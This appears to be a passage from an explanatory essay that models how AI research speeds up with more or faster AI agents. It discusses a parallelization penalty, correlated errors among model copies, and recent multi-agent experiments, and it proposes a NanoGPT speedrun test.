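AI researchers can also share what they know more easily than people can. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, measured how much this helps. They gave copies of a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 hours to work on each of 12 problems that a computer can score, such as speeding up code for AI chips or writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof. Some copies worked alone, and others worked in teams of ten that shared notes in an online forum.

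On a machine-learning problem called graph node classification, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 out of 100 on average, while a team of ten scored 79.0. Teams of ten also beat the best of ten separate agents on seven of the other 11 problems. The teams and the separate agents worked for the same amount of time, so the difference came from what the teammates shared.

Trammell adds that, unlike some human researchers, AI models will presumably not leave a leading company to start a competitor. In some growth models, technological progress is considerably faster without such departures.

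### Faster researchers and more capable ones

The parallelization penalty applies to running more copies of an AI, but not to making each copy think faster. If λ is 0.4, running 50 times as many copies makes discovery only 4.8 times as fast, while making each copy think 50 times as fast makes discovery 50 times as fast. Suppose AI increases the total amount of thinking 2,500-fold. If the increase comes entirely from extra copies, discovery becomes 23 times as fast. If there are 50 times as many researchers and each thinks 50 times as fast, it becomes 239 times as fast.

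But faster thinking does not make experiments finish sooner. If waiting for experiments takes up 20% of a researcher's time, thinking 50 times as fast speeds up the work only 4.6-fold. Running 50 times as many copies would give about the same gain if λ were 0.4.

Extra time can also be worth less than extra researchers. Wang and colleagues found that on graph node classification, a single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. An agent that thought and ran experiments twice as fast would have scored only 0.7 points higher after 6 hours, whereas using a team of two raised the 6-hour average by 5.4 points. Under a parallelization penalty, doubling the speed should have helped more than doubling the number of agents. A likely reason for the result is that a lone agent settles on one approach and gets stuck, while a second agent may try a better one. The result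 comes from one problem and one small model, and a model that can keep making progress for longer would gain more from speed.

If some discoveries require more capable researchers, adding more researchers or faster ones may not be enough. λ describes the effect of adding more researchers of the same kind, so in that case it would understate what more capable AI could contribute. Trammell expects AI systems to improve their "research taste", or judgment about what to work on, much faster than people do.

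Wang and colleagues tested how far using more agents can make up for weaker ones by comparing teams of small Qwen agents with GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, at equal cost. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. On the proof-writing problem, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one Qwen team. But for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the best of eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, while the best of the five GPT-5.6-sol agents scored 47.9. The Qwen teams won on four of the eight problems in this comparison.

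Having more researchers can therefore make up for some differences in ability, at least when a computer can identify the best attempt. But in much of research, recognizing the best idea takes about as much ability as having it, so a large group of weak researchers could overlook a good idea that one of them had.

### Copies that think alike

Trammell calls the lack of diversity among today's AI copies a severe limitation. Even if every copy were as smart as Einstein, they would share the same biases. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects AI copies to become more diverse eventually, because neural networks are far easier to modify than human brains.

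A simple calculation shows how much shared biases could matter. Suppose N researchers each judge how promising an experiment is, and the laboratory averages their judgments. If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is ρ, the average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

researchers whose errors are independent. With a ρ of 0.1, ten copies are worth 5.3 independent researchers, a hundred are worth 9.2, and no number is worth more than ten. Correlated errors can therefore impose a ceiling instead of a constant λ. People make correlated errors too, so this is a reason for a heavier penalty on AI only to the extent that ρ is higher for copies of one model.

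Adding copies brings diminishing returns even if their errors are independent. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 independent attempts should achieve about 90% of the gain from the best of 100. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the best of 50 separate agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did. This result could occur even if the agents were not repeating each other's work.

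The expected best of N attempts exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Suppose each round of research adopts only the best of N proposals, and the average proposal achieves nothing. Progress per round is then proportional to √(2 ln N), which makes λ about 1/(2 ln N), or roughly 0.1 with a hundred researchers and 0.04 with a million. Real research wastes less because it can often combine several good proposals. More varied researchers would also help, since doubling the standard deviation doubles the gain from any number of attempts.

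Evidence is mixed on how varied AI-generated research ideas are. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) used one, three, five or seven agents to look for gaps in existing research on ten tasks. The best gap scored 4.1 on average with one agent and 4.0 with seven, so the extra agents did not find better gaps. The number of gaps per task fell from 6.2 to 3.9, but this is poor evidence of duplication because the system kept only gaps on which enough agents agreed.

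In *AutoScientists* (2026), by contrast, agents divided themselves into three teams to improve a program that trains a language model. One team worked on the model's architecture, one on the training schedule and one on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model during training. The teams found seven quite different improvements in 93 experiments, whereas a single agent found none in 100. Since the number of experiments was about the same, the teams did better because they chose better experiments. This suggests that copies of a model can explore varied ideas if they divide up the problem, although the comparison covers only one program.

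Sharing information can reduce variety. Wang and colleagues also tested teams of up to 100 agents on four of their problems. On all four, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and on two it did worse than the best of 100 agents working separately. They cite earlier findings that large groups of people or language models tend to converge on one solution. So although easy communication helps ten copies, it may make a hundred copies perform worse.

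### Experiments that vary the number of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested 260 configurations across six sets of tasks, from web research to software engineering. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each team member had fewer. In the research equation, dividing the work this way makes no difference if λ is 1, helps if λ is above 1 and hurts if it is below 1.

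The results differed between tasks. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In a planning task based on the video game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. To make a stone wall in the game, an agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe and another checked the available materials, although every agent could already see them. Financial analysis is easier to divide because different agents can search different sources.

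Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that teams helped most where individual agents rarely succeeded. On the proof-writing problem, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. The penalty for adding agents to a given problem may therefore grow as models improve, although better models can also attempt harder problems.

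Kim and colleagues report that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for agents with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, rather than the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

How a team works together can matter more than its size. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the best of ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Both setups used the same model, total number of agents and time, so this is a small example of better parallelization technology. Averaged over all 12 problems, the advantage of teams of ten over separate agents grew from 10% with ten agents in total to 27% with 100. Giving each team a manager to assign the work made the results worse, even though a coordinator had helped in financial analysis.

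Some groups of AI agents have kept improving as they grew well beyond 100 members. *Agensh* (2026) had agents reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. After six hours, the result passed 33.9% of tests with one agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. However, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in building web applications, the amount of text each agent had to process was lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of that text. The amount of text processed reflects the resources a team uses rather than how fast it makes progress.

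Other experiments add equipment along with agents. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built at Meta that gives each agent its own graphics processor, so eight agents can run about eight times as many experiments as one. However, results did not improve in proportion to the number of experiments. When eight agents ran for 72 hours instead of 24, the system's average rank in 30 machine-learning competitions rose only from the 81.5th percentile to the 83.1st.

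*ENPIRE* (2026) gives each agent its own robot and finds that adding agent-robot pairs greatly shortens the time needed to find a reliable way to control the robots. Neither system shows what would happen if a growing number of AI researchers had to share a fixed stock of chips or robots. The parallelization penalty would be larger in that case, because agents would have to wait for each other's experiments.

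### Separating duplication from growing difficulty

Calculating λ directly from scores like these can be misleading. In *Agensh*, 128 agents passed 1.5 times as many tests as one agent, which would make λ only 0.08. But the remaining tests may have been much harder to pass, and scores can't exceed 100%. Trammell warns that experiments must separate the diminishing returns to parallel work (λ) from the increasing difficulty of further progress (β).

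The research equation shows how to separate them. If N equally able agents work on a problem for a time t, starting from a level of technology A₀, then

A^β = A₀^β + β N^λ t

The number of agents N and the time t appear only in the product N^λ t, so N agents reach any given level N^λ times as fast as one agent, whatever β is. We can therefore find λ by comparing how long different numbers of agents take to reach the *same* score.

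The *Agensh* scores after six hours are not enough to calculate λ. We also need to know how long one agent would take to pass 50.9% of the tests, the share that 128 agents passed in six hours. The table shows three possibilities.

| Time one agent would need | λ |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.14 |
| 60 hours | 0.47 |
| 600 hours | 0.95 |

The same scores after six hours are therefore compatible with a heavy penalty or almost none.

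In Wang and colleagues' data on graph node classification, two agents achieved more in 6 hours than one did in 12, so λ was above 1 at that size. Going from 64 to 100 agents in one team lowered the score, so λ was below zero there. A constant λ would be a poor approximation even for this one problem and teams of at most 100 agents.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. In a popular version of this challenge, the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. The speedrun suits this test because training time is an objective score. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained an agent to propose improvements in the speedrun, but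 did not compare different numbers of agents.

Trammell suggests measuring progress over a fixed period and finding the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead. To separate λ from β, experimenters should record when each population of agents reaches each training speed, not just the best speed at the end.

A second test would repeat the experiment with better coordination tools to see how far that point moves. Repeating it with successive generations of AI software would also help estimate θ, the percentage by which the ceiling on useful research input rises when technology improves by 1%. For example, if software became twice as efficient and the useful number of equally able agents rose from 50 to 200, θ would be 2. With an r of 1.2, the ceiling would then rise fast enough to allow an explosion.

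A small model like NanoGPT trains much faster than a frontier model, so the agents could run many rounds of experiments in a day. The test would therefore leave out most of the delay that long training runs cause in frontier research.
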